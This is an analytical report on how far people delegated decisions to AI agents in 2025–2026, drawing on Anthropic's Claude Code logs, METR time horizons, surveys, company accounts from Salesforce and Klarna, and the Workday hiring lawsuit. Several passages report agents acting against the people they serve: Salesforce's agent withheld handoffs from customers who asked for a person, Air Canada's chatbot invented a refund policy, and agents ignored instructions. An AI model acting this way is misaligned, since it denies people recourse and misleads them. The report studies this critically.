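A person takes part in 83% of this company's tool calls but only 9% of its jobs. Someone who counted only the calls would think it was a closely supervised software company, although its agents decide 100 insurance claims with nobody checking. Anthropic acknowledges that its method overrepresents long sequences of actions such as repeated file edits. The share of jobs with a person involved could be higher or lower than 73%, depending on how closely people supervised the shorter jobs.

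The ratings have errors in both directions. When Anthropic's researchers checked some by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, but these cover only the involvement Claude could find in the context of each call. If an insurance company's agent drafts a decision and a clerk approves it in another program, the call may appear to have no human involvement even though the clerk decided, so the real figure could be above 73%.

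A person can also be involved "in some way" without judging the agent's actions. Anthropic notes that a transcript can contain a person's words even when that person isn't directing the agent, as when software checks a user's message against a site's rules. A customer who asks for a refund could look like the human in the loop even though the agent is the one refusing the request.

People appeared to be less involved in harder work, where agents had more choices to make. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are thousands of them, or because complex work comes disproportionately from experienced users.

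Anthropic also had Claude rate each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Scoring the two separately at least distinguishes how risky an action was from how much supervision it had.

| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
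| Trading cryptocurrency for profit without instructions for each trade | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Few groups scored high on both scales. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests, and it can't tell whether the trades involved real money. The scores are more useful for comparing groups than as absolute measurements. Still, it seems odd that independent trading has a risk score only half a point above meeting reminders, since a bad trade can be expensive. If the trades were real, people were delegating possibly consequential decisions about money, even though the average scores look reassuring.

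The 73% figure is compatible with the Economic Index's 77% automation rate for API requests, because a person can approve the result of an automated task.

### Time horizons and running time

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily, without sharp jumps when new models came out, so something besides better models must have contributed. Another is that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but very few turns in Claude Code lasted even 45 minutes.

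METR's figure is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long a skilled human would take, and it doesn't depend on how fast the model works. METR gives models many tasks, estimates how success falls as the human time rises, and finds the point where the chance is 50%. A simple version of the curve is:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ time horizon)ᵏ)*

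The number k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and the horizon is five hours, the model has an 83% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 20-hour task. Someone who wanted 80% reliability would have to keep tasks to about an hour and a quarter or less.

Suppose a programmer would need five hours to move a website's customer accounts to a new database. An agent does the job in 30 minutes but stops three times to ask a question, which divides the work into turns of 5, 10, 8 and 7 minutes. METR would count this as a five-hour task, while the longest turn in Claude Code's log would be ten minutes. A reader can't tell from this gap whether the user was holding the agent back.

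Anthropic explains this difference and cautions that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but says that together they suggest people gave models less freedom than the models could handle. The comparison gives that claim little support, since a 42-minute turn could contain work that would take a person a full day. METR's tests also have no human interaction or real-world consequences, and a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. A user who checks on the agent more often than its test scores suggest is necessary may just want fewer failures.

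The steady growth is better evidence, but it could have come from users growing more confident, choosing larger tasks or benefiting from improvements to Claude Code. The staff data are ambiguous too, because stronger models could explain both the higher success rate and the drop in interventions. Some overhang is plausible, especially for work that is easy to test, but the logs don't show how large it was.

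Models have since improved quickly on METR's tests. As of January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was still about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so the new estimate was well above the earlier trend. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that these abilities were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

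The estimate for Opus 4.6 already showed this problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time and had often guessed how long they would take people. Equal proportional increases in task length also don't bring equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

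These hours measure how difficult a task is, but Jellyfish Research treated them as running time when it used an older METR trend to predict that agents would be able to run for up to four hours on one task by the end of 2026. A longer time horizon need not make agents run longer, since a faster model could finish harder work in the same time.

Success on real work has also lagged behind the tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

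*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with projections in METR's units. One projection was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure at 80% success (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The projection was converted from a different index of AI ability, so this isn't a direct test of METR's own results. But if agents fail at a fifth of the jobs that would take a colleague 12 minutes, people have a good reason to keep checking on them, even when they sometimes finish a day's work alone.

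### What developers said they could delegate

In August 2025, Anthropic also asked its own staff what they could delegate. It surveyed 132 engineers, interviewed 53 people and studied internal Claude Code data. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, workers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. They also reported succeeding at technical work outside their usual expertise.

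The wording makes this number less exact than it looks. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the study, includes a question about what share of their work people expect to be able to "fully delegate" to Claude in a year. The lowest answer is 0–20%. If the question about current work used the same ranges, "up to 20%" includes engineers who could delegate nothing. The question also doesn't specify whether work still counts as fully delegated if someone checks it afterwards. An engineer who hands over a whole bug fix and then reads the result could reasonably answer either way.

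In Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, around 33% thought AI could do 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and about 4% said their entire job. The Decoder's headline was *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. The three groups add up to 51% of users, but the largest group's range starts at 30%, so only the other two, 18% of users, clearly put the share above half. These answers also describe what users believed AI could do, and they may still do some of those tasks themselves.

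Most developers weren't giving agents much work in mid-2025. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran its annual survey from May 29 to June 23, just after Codex and Copilot's agent launched. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports 49,009 responses from 166 countries. Our World in Data gives the basic question as "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" Of those who answered, 47.1% said they used them daily and another 17.7% weekly.

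Agent use was much lower, with only 14% of developers using agents daily and 38% having no plans to use them, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Among those who used agents, 70% said the agents saved time on certain tasks. But 87% of developers worried about the accuracy of agents' output and 81% about security and privacy. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in AI tools fell while their use increased.

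Distrust is evidence against the idea that developers were handing over control because they had come to trust the tools. It doesn't prove that they were checking the output, since a busy developer can doubt an answer and use it anyway. The sample isn't random, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Comparing the results with 2026 is also difficult because the newer question covers "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work" and lists kinds of tools, so a rise could partly reflect the wording.

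Outside software, Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* asked workers what happened to AI's output. They used 66% of outputs as produced or with minor revisions, but only 6% unchanged, so someone edited most outputs before using them. Editing is decent evidence that a person judged the work, although someone can quickly correct the wording without examining the main conclusion.

### How professionals supervised agents

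Watching developers at work avoids some of the problems with both surveys and logs. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 professionals for 45 minutes each between August and October 2025 and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years' experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people trust the AI and don't carefully review its code.

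The observed developers gave agents a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. This helps explain why the median turn in Claude Code was so short, since even a developer with an ambitious project can divide it into small requests and look at each result.

Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made. Another three set the requirements and let the agent lead. They did not necessarily read its code, but they watched what the program did, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software. The last developer wrote his own code and used the agent for explanations. Huang and colleagues write in summary that professionals validate all of an agent's output, but this is true of the three who let the agent lead only if testing a program counts as validating its code.

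The nine who reviewed every change were working in their own fields, and the three who didn't were working outside theirs. The sample is far too small for an estimate, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who has never built a login system can tell whether it lets users in, but may not recognize code that stores their passwords unsafely. As some of Anthropic's engineers reported, agents help people most noticeably with work they couldn't do before, and people are least able to judge an agent's choices in that work.

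In the survey, developers said they had to change the agent's code about half the time. Twelve said agents were unsuitable for replacing human expertise or decisions, and none said they were suitable. Eight ruled agents out for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks. No respondent thought agents were suitable for completely autonomous work, and one described "always reading the output and steering".

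These answers probably overstate how closely developers in general supervised agents. People tend to be more careful when a researcher is watching, and few professionals would admit to accepting code they hadn't checked. Only 249 of the 4,141 people the researchers contacted replied. But Huang and colleagues recruited from projects about AI tools, so the respondents were probably more enthusiastic than average. If even they rejected full autonomy, ordinary developers probably hadn't embraced it by late 2025.

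*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that oversight begins while developers configure an agent and plan its work, and continues through repeated checks. A developer who bars an agent from the customer database has set an important limit before the session starts, but the log may contain no approval or interruption to show it. Auto-approving an agent's actions within such limits is much safer than auto-approving them when the agent has access to everything.

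*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies Sheridan's later work on human supervision of machines to coding agents. Its participants were regular users who could bring a task with a clear goal to a 40-minute session. This is a sensible way to study supervision, but it excludes people who had given up on agents and work where the agent helps choose the goal. The study can therefore show how people control an agent after deciding what they want, but not whether they have started leaving that decision to AI.

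### More agents and larger tasks in 2026

Close review became harder as agents produced more code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues in which one developer's weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Another said changes were piling up because agents wrote them faster than people could review them. The case study examines a project where reading all the code wasn't realistic, so the person in charge had to rely on other controls, including agents that reviewed other agents' work.

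It also cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them understanding the code less well. When the same people had to extend the program without the agent, they lost most of their advantage. Someone who understands a program less well is also worse at judging the next change, so supervision could get worse even if the person spends as much time on it.

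Codex logs show people giving agents more to do. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, over 10% of users ran three or more agents simultaneously at least once. The share of individual users who requested at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Like METR's estimates, this one measures human time, and a single large request is enough for a user to count, even if all their other requests were small. Because the figure is based on requests, it doesn't show how many of the large tasks succeeded.

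Running several agents at once changes supervision more than a longer turn does. A developer who watches one agent for 45 minutes can follow most of what it does. Three agents working in parallel can do the same amount of work in 15 minutes, so each turn is shorter, but the developer has less attention for each agent. A measure based on the longest turns would therefore miss one of the main ways people could lose track of agents' choices.

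OpenAI's researchers also worked with several agents at once. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an automated "research intern" by September 2026 that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, chose which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't measure how often researchers overruled an agent's recommendation.

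Codex use grew fastest outside its original audience of software developers. Many of these newer users can't read the code an agent writes, so they have to judge it by its results. That may be enough for a lawyer who wants a program to rename files, because mistakes are easy to see. It is much less adequate for a program that sorts clients' documents by legal relevance, because the lawyer may never learn which documents it left out.

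## What companies reported and what their deployed agents did

Companies outside the software industry publish few records of what their agents do, so most of the evidence from 2025 is what they told surveys, investors and the press. In the summer of 2025, surveys put the share of companies using AI at about one in ten or nearly nine in ten, depending on who asked and how. Neither figure shows whether AI made decisions that no person reviewed. Studies of agents in daily use provide better evidence of that, as do accounts of companies that let agents deal with their customers.

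### The Census Bureau's change of question

The share of US firms using AI rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the main official source on firms' use of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reproduces the survey question from those years, which asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. A furniture maker that used AI only to screen job applicants could reasonably have said no.

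According to the news site TechInformed, the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function in November 2025, and reported use almost doubled. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts reported use at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

Most of the jump in reported AI use in late 2025 came from the new wording of the Census question. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that use grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 on the old question. At that pace, 9.7% in early August would have become about 11.5% by early December, well below the 17% or more recorded with the new question. A chart that joins the two series would show a surge in AI use that didn't happen. One Census economist opposed the change because it ended the old trend line, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting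 business AI adoption*. Ramp, which sells expense software, supported the change.

The new question is more useful for studying delegation, since companies make many consequential decisions in departments such as human resources and accounting. But a firm where one person drafts job advertisements with a chatbot gives the same answer as a firm whose software rejects applicants. The question also doesn't separate agents from other AI. The old version's examples included machine learning, so a "yes" could refer to a forecasting program that a factory had run for years.

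Counting firms also gives a bakery the same weight as a national retailer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The weighted figure counts a firm's whole workforce even if only one department uses AI, so it isn't the share of workers who used AI. In August 2026, Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* still showed use rising with firm size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

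### McKinsey's questions about agents

McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, asked about agents directly in a survey answered by 1,993 people at all levels of their organizations between June 25 and July 29, 2025. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88% of them said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. The survey defined agents as systems that are built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and can act in the real world, planning and carrying out several steps of a workflow.

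By that definition, 39% of respondents said their organizations were experimenting with agents and another 23% said they were scaling them, which together make up the widely quoted 62%. "Scaling" meant expanding the use of agents within at least one business function, and most of the organizations doing so were scaling them in only one or two. No more than 10% of respondents reported scaling agents in any one function, including risk, human resources (which usually handles hiring), and strategy and corporate finance (which usually handles major investments).

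Even that 10% is too high an estimate of delegation, because the definition depends on what an agent is capable of. An agent that plans six steps but waits for approval before each one would qualify.

The survey also counts respondents, not companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) calls it a survey of 1,993 companies, but respondents could share an employer, and a junior employee may not know what another department is testing. The figures for particular industries depend on very few people. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* reports that 16% of respondents in media and telecommunications were scaling agents in service operations, which includes customer care. That industry had 93 respondents, so the 16% is about 15 people.

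McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, finds that the growth in agents came almost entirely from large organizations.

| Respondents who reported | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling agents, at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling agents, at smaller organizations | 22% | 22% |
| Some effect of AI on operating profit | 39% | 37% |

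In 2026, half of respondents also said AI helped them make better decisions, which is assistance. And 32% said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the features with coding agents. Agents clearly affected those spending decisions, but the finding gives no reason to think agents made them.

Respondents were poor at predicting how AI would affect their workforce. In 2025, 32% expected it to cause a reduction within a year, but in 2026 only 14% of those at organizations using AI said it had contributed to one. Firms in the Census survey were better at predicting whether they would use AI at all. Around 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use it within six months, and actual use by the end of June was in line with this (Federal Reserve, 2026). Executives' forecasts about agents deserve less trust than their reports of current use, because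 it is harder to predict how much work a tool will take over than to decide whether to buy it.

### From one pilot to an adopter

One trial in one office is enough to make an organization an adopter. To see how little this can reveal about decisions, suppose that 100 companies each make 100,000 decisions a year about refunds, orders and job applicants. They match McKinsey's 2025 shares:

| Companies | Stage | Decisions per company that agents settle without a person | Total |
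|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | No agents | 0 | 0 |
| 39 | Experimenting | 100 | 3,900 |
| 23 | Scaling | 2,000 | 46,000 |

A survey would find that 62% of these companies had adopted agents. But agents would settle only 49,900 of 10 million decisions, or 0.5%.

The adoption rate can also hide a great deal of delegation. Suppose one of the 23 scaling companies is a payments firm that makes 10 million decisions a year and lets agents settle half of them. Agents would settle 5 million of the group's 19.9 million decisions, or about 25%, but the adoption rate would still be 62%. A useful survey would therefore collect the number of decisions of a given kind each company made and the number that took effect before anyone looked at them.

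### How often people stepped in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of agents already serving users. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents in production or in pilots. These agents worked in 26 fields, with finance and banking among the most common.

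Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helped clinicians get insurance approval always looked up the patient's coverage, checked whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. It had some freedom within each task but couldn't change the order or the objective. Only one agent explored freely, and it worked in an isolated test environment.

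The teams restricted their agents mainly because they found them unreliable. One agent that investigated software failures could read the company's systems and write reports for engineers, but couldn't change anything. Many teams also gave their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes inside a company do less harm and a colleague can correct them. Employees were the main users of 52% of the agents in the survey.

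This is good evidence that typical business agents in 2025 were tightly controlled. But companies could still delegate decisions to agents that took only a few steps. For example, a shop's agent could look up an order, read the returns policy, refuse the refund and email the customer. Those four steps would put it among the most tightly controlled agents in the survey, even though the customer would receive the refusal before any employee saw it.

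Pan and colleagues' finding that 74% of deployed agents relied on people to validate their output has a similar weakness. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so the figure represents about 23 agents, and it covers checks during development as well as in daily use. Some teams had a second AI model score each answer, sent the low-scoring ones to an expert and checked a random sample of the rest. If such a team had 1,000 answers, of which 900 scored well, and sampled 5% of those, people would read the 100 low-scoring answers and 45 of the others. The team could truthfully say that people validated the agent's work, even though the other 855 answers went out unread.

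The sample probably leans toward careful teams. Pan and colleagues found respondents through a Berkeley conference and course, an industry meetup and professional networks, and they describe their results as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as estimates for all agents. They also looked for agents that had reached real users. The sample would miss teams that gave an agent too much freedom and had to shut it down, and teams that preferred not to discuss what their agents were deciding.

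### What the products allowed

The AI Agent Index shows agents with fewer restraints because it describes products rather than how companies set them up. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025, including 13 for business workflows, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. They rated autonomy on five levels, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the fourth level, the agent needs a person's approval for some actions, and at the fifth, the person can only watch.

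Business agents received different ratings for the design stage and for deployment. An employee designing an agent chooses its triggers, permitted actions and limits. Once the agent is running, an event such as a new email can start it, and it often operates between the third and fifth levels. Staufer and colleagues found that deployed agents in six products, including Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise, could carry out tasks with no human involvement. HubSpot's agents, which work with customer records, require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it.

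Companies could buy fully autonomous agents in 2025, but most of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied chose not to use full autonomy. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 had built their own systems, and a company with the engineers to do that may set tighter limits than one that buys a finished product and accepts its settings.

The Index can't show how common unsupervised agents were, because Staufer and colleagues required all 30 entries to be able to make consequential decisions without continuous user input. They worked from public documents and didn't test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive corrections. Four products, including HubSpot's, had no documented way to stop a running agent, and for many business agents it was unclear whether a customer could monitor individual runs. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent told people by default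 that they were dealing with an AI. People who don't know that a machine refused their request have less reason to ask for a person to review it.

### Refunds, complaints and who decides them

Among ordinary business functions, delegation is easiest to imagine in customer service. The agent talks to the customer directly, so there may be no employee to check its decision before it takes effect. Most of the sums are small, but a disputed payment of several hundred dollars matters to the customer who has to pay it.

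Companies usually report how many conversations their agents "handled" or "resolved". The table below shows four ways an agent might handle a request to return a coat.

| What happens | Who decides about the refund? |
|---|---|
| The agent explains the policy and fills in a form, and an employee approves the refund | The employee |
| The agent checks that the customer bought the coat within 30 days, and a fixed rule issues the refund | The people who wrote the rule |
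| The customer is late but says the zip was faulty, and the agent judges whether to believe it | The agent |
| The agent wrongly says that no refund is possible, and the customer gives up | The agent, though the company may have no record of a decision |

In the last case the agent doesn't need access to the payment system. Air Canada had the opposite problem when its chatbot invented a refund policy. Ivanova (2025) recounts in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the airline argued it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said, but had to give the customer back $880.

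### Salesforce's help site

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a product for building agents, and put it on its own help site in October 2024. The company therefore had a commercial reason to report good results. Its figures for the site changed a good deal as the number of conversations grew:

| Reported | Conversations so far | Resolved by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | More than 500,000 | Over 84% |
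| Summer 2025 | More than 1 million | About 85% |
| A later account | 2.6 million | 63% |

The April figures come from Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025). Salesforce (2025) gave the summer figures in an article that also put the agent's workload at 45,000 conversations a week, or roughly 195,000 a month, on a site with 3 to 4 million monthly visits. The 63% figure comes from a later Salesforce article about moving support staff to other jobs. The agent may not have become worse, since only selected customers could use it at first and a wider group probably brought harder questions. Salesforce may also have changed what it counted as resolved.

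Salesforce's agent at first passed only 1% of conversations to a person. Slowey told VentureBeat that staff were high-fiving each other over the low rate until they read the conversations and found that the agent had kept trying to help customers who were asking for a person. Salesforce changed its approach, and the handoff rate rose to 5%.

If the early 84% resolution rate and the 1% handoff rate applied to the same conversations, about 15% of conversations, or 150,000 in a million, ended with the problem unresolved and no person involved. Answering technical questions on a help site involves few consequential decisions, but the agent was also deciding who could speak to a person, and for a while nobody at Salesforce was reviewing how it made those decisions. The company found the fault by reading transcripts, after customers had had a bad experience.

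Salesforce also cut its support staff from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because it needed "less heads", its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a podcast (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). By then AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with almost identical satisfaction scores. The scores are hard to compare because the human staff presumably got the problems that the AI agents couldn't solve.

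Headlines about 4,000 layoffs overstated what Benioff had said. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, pointed out that he called the change a "rebalance" and said many staff had moved to sales and other work. Salesforce later said that it had redeployed hundreds of engineers and had not refilled some posts. The number of support staff fell by 44%, but support costs had fallen by only 17% since the start of 2025, according to *Salesforce 'Needs Less Heads,' So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025). The timing of the departures or the cost of running the agent could explain part of the difference.

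A smaller support team is weak evidence of delegation, because an agent that only explains how to reset a password can replace many hours of work without making any important decisions. Benioff's broader claim that AI did up to half of all work at Salesforce is even weaker evidence. In *The new CEO flex*, Goldman (2025) asked the companies behind several such percentages how they had calculated them, and their spokespeople declined to give details.

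By the end of 2025 Salesforce was recommending less freedom for agents in important work. The Information reported that its executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes senior vice president Sanjna Parulekar as saying "we all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". The problems included agents ignoring instructions and losing track of their task when a user asked about something else.

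Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reported that Salesforce called this account an oversimplification. But the company's own description is similar. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) recommends using a language model to work out what the customer wants and fixed rules to carry out any critical action, because a business "cannot hallucinate a financial transaction". Salesforce, which sells the software that holds the rules, presents this as progress rather than retreat.

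Fixed rules return much of the decision to the people who write them, but not all of it. Suppose a shop accepts returns of unwanted goods for 30 days and damaged goods for 90. On day 60, a customer writes that a coat "was like this when I opened it" and attaches a photograph. The refund or refusal will follow the rule exactly, but the language model still determines which one the customer gets, because it has to decide whether the message describes damage.

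### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, gave its assistant tasks closer to real decisions. At its launch in February 2024, according to the trade magazine Chain Store Age, the assistant could handle refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes and incorrect invoices, and explain customers' spending limits. Customers could ask for a person instead. In its first month, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and the company said it did the work of 700 full-time staff.

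"Managing" a refund could refer to any row of the coat table. The programmer and writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to human support. Ivanova reports that he called it basically a filter in front of the support team. One person's test can't represent millions of chats, but it suggests that some of the chats Klarna counted involved no decision. The number of people who lost a payment dispute without a Klarna employee reading it would be far more informative than the two-thirds figure.

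In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting staff so that customers could always reach a person. The recruitment started as a pilot with two freelance workers, though many reports treated it as the end of an experiment. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing most employees who left. The AI assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, according to CX Dive, a news site about customer service.

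Six months later Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Both figures measure the amount of work, not how much the assistant could decide. The saving is also hard to attribute to the assistant. According to the newsletter Fintech Takes, Klarna's customer service and operations costs were falling before the assistant existed. They fell by $47 million in 2023 and by $37 million in 2024, the year the assistant launched.

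Klarna is still better evidence of delegation than Salesforce, because its assistant dealt with large numbers of disputes and refunds, which are decisions about customers' money. Only records of individual cases would show how many it settled.

### Failed pilots and promised returns

IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting, surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025. The executives said that one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return and that 16% had spread across the whole company. Ivanova also reports that 64% of them said fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the value. Goldman's article cites research from firms such as Gartner suggesting that many agent projects will fail by 2027 because their value is unclear.

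In July 2025, Challapally and three co-authors published *The GenAI Divide*, one of the best-known reports of this kind, with Project NANDA, an initiative that began at MIT. They labeled it "preliminary findings". Pan and colleagues describe it as a study of economic viability from the perspective of executives at companies trying to integrate agents. Such executives know whether a project met its budget, but they may not know who checked its output. They may also call a project a failure because it missed an ambitious target or because nobody measured the result.

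Failed pilots make it less likely that agents were running large parts of these companies, because a company that abandons an agent has to give the agent's work back to people or older software. They also help explain why so few of McKinsey's respondents had moved past experiments. But return on investment and delegation are separate. A tool that helps lawyers search contracts could pay for itself many times over while the lawyers make every decision. An agent could also meet its financial target by wrongly refusing refunds, since the company keeps the money.

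## Where AI decided about jobs, credit, care and benefits

The clearest evidence of software making consequential decisions comes from systems older than coding agents. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program to decide whom to accuse of fraud from 2013 to 2015, and in 2022 doctors at the insurer Cigna signed denials in about a second each. There is much less direct evidence about the language models of 2025, and most of it comes from manager surveys funded by résumé websites and from chats in which people asked an AI for advice about their private lives.

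### The Workday lawsuit

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting platform and was rejected every time. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI puts Black, female, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two others: Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters.

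Workday says employers can switch these features off or ignore them. Its chief responsibility officer, Kelly Trindel, said the AI doesn't make hiring decisions and Workday didn't design it to reject candidates automatically (UC Today's *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature*). But the complaint quotes Workday's website as advertising faster hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Dispositioning a candidate means recording an outcome, such as a rejection.

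Even if Trindel is right, an employer could still delegate rejections to the software if its recruiters opened only the applications rated strong. The most useful figure would be how often recruiters interviewed people with low ratings, but the 2025 order doesn't include it.

One of Mobley's rejections looks automatic. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) recounts his allegation that he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. A recruiter probably didn't read the application at that hour. But the rejection could have come from a fixed rule, such as one that excludes anyone without a required license, in which case the people who wrote the rule made the decision. Judge Rita Lin made the same distinction in 2025, writing that if Workday's software only applied criteria the employer had chosen, it would be no different from a spreadsheet.

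The plaintiffs don't have to prove delegation to win. Their main theory is disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. Under that theory, the AI only has to take part in the decision, for instance by giving the employer a low rating of an applicant. A victory for Mobley could therefore leave open whether recruiters read the applications, and so would a victory for Workday, since a fully automatic system can treat all groups alike.

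The court has so far decided which claims may continue, not whether they are true. In July 2024 Lin let Mobley sue Workday as an agent of the employers but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim. She has since held that the federal age law covers job applicants, HR Dive reports, and refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

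Some of the most useful evidence may stay private. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 another judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results.

Workday estimated that employers had used its tools to reject about 1.1 billion applications and that the case could therefore cover hundreds of millions of people, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The company argued that notifying so many applicants would be unreasonable. Lin replied that the estimate ignored the limits on who could join, which exclude anyone whose application the AI never rated.

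Employers can reject large numbers of applicants without using AI. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) cites testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. About 92% of applications therefore led to no offer, and most would have failed whether a person or software read them.

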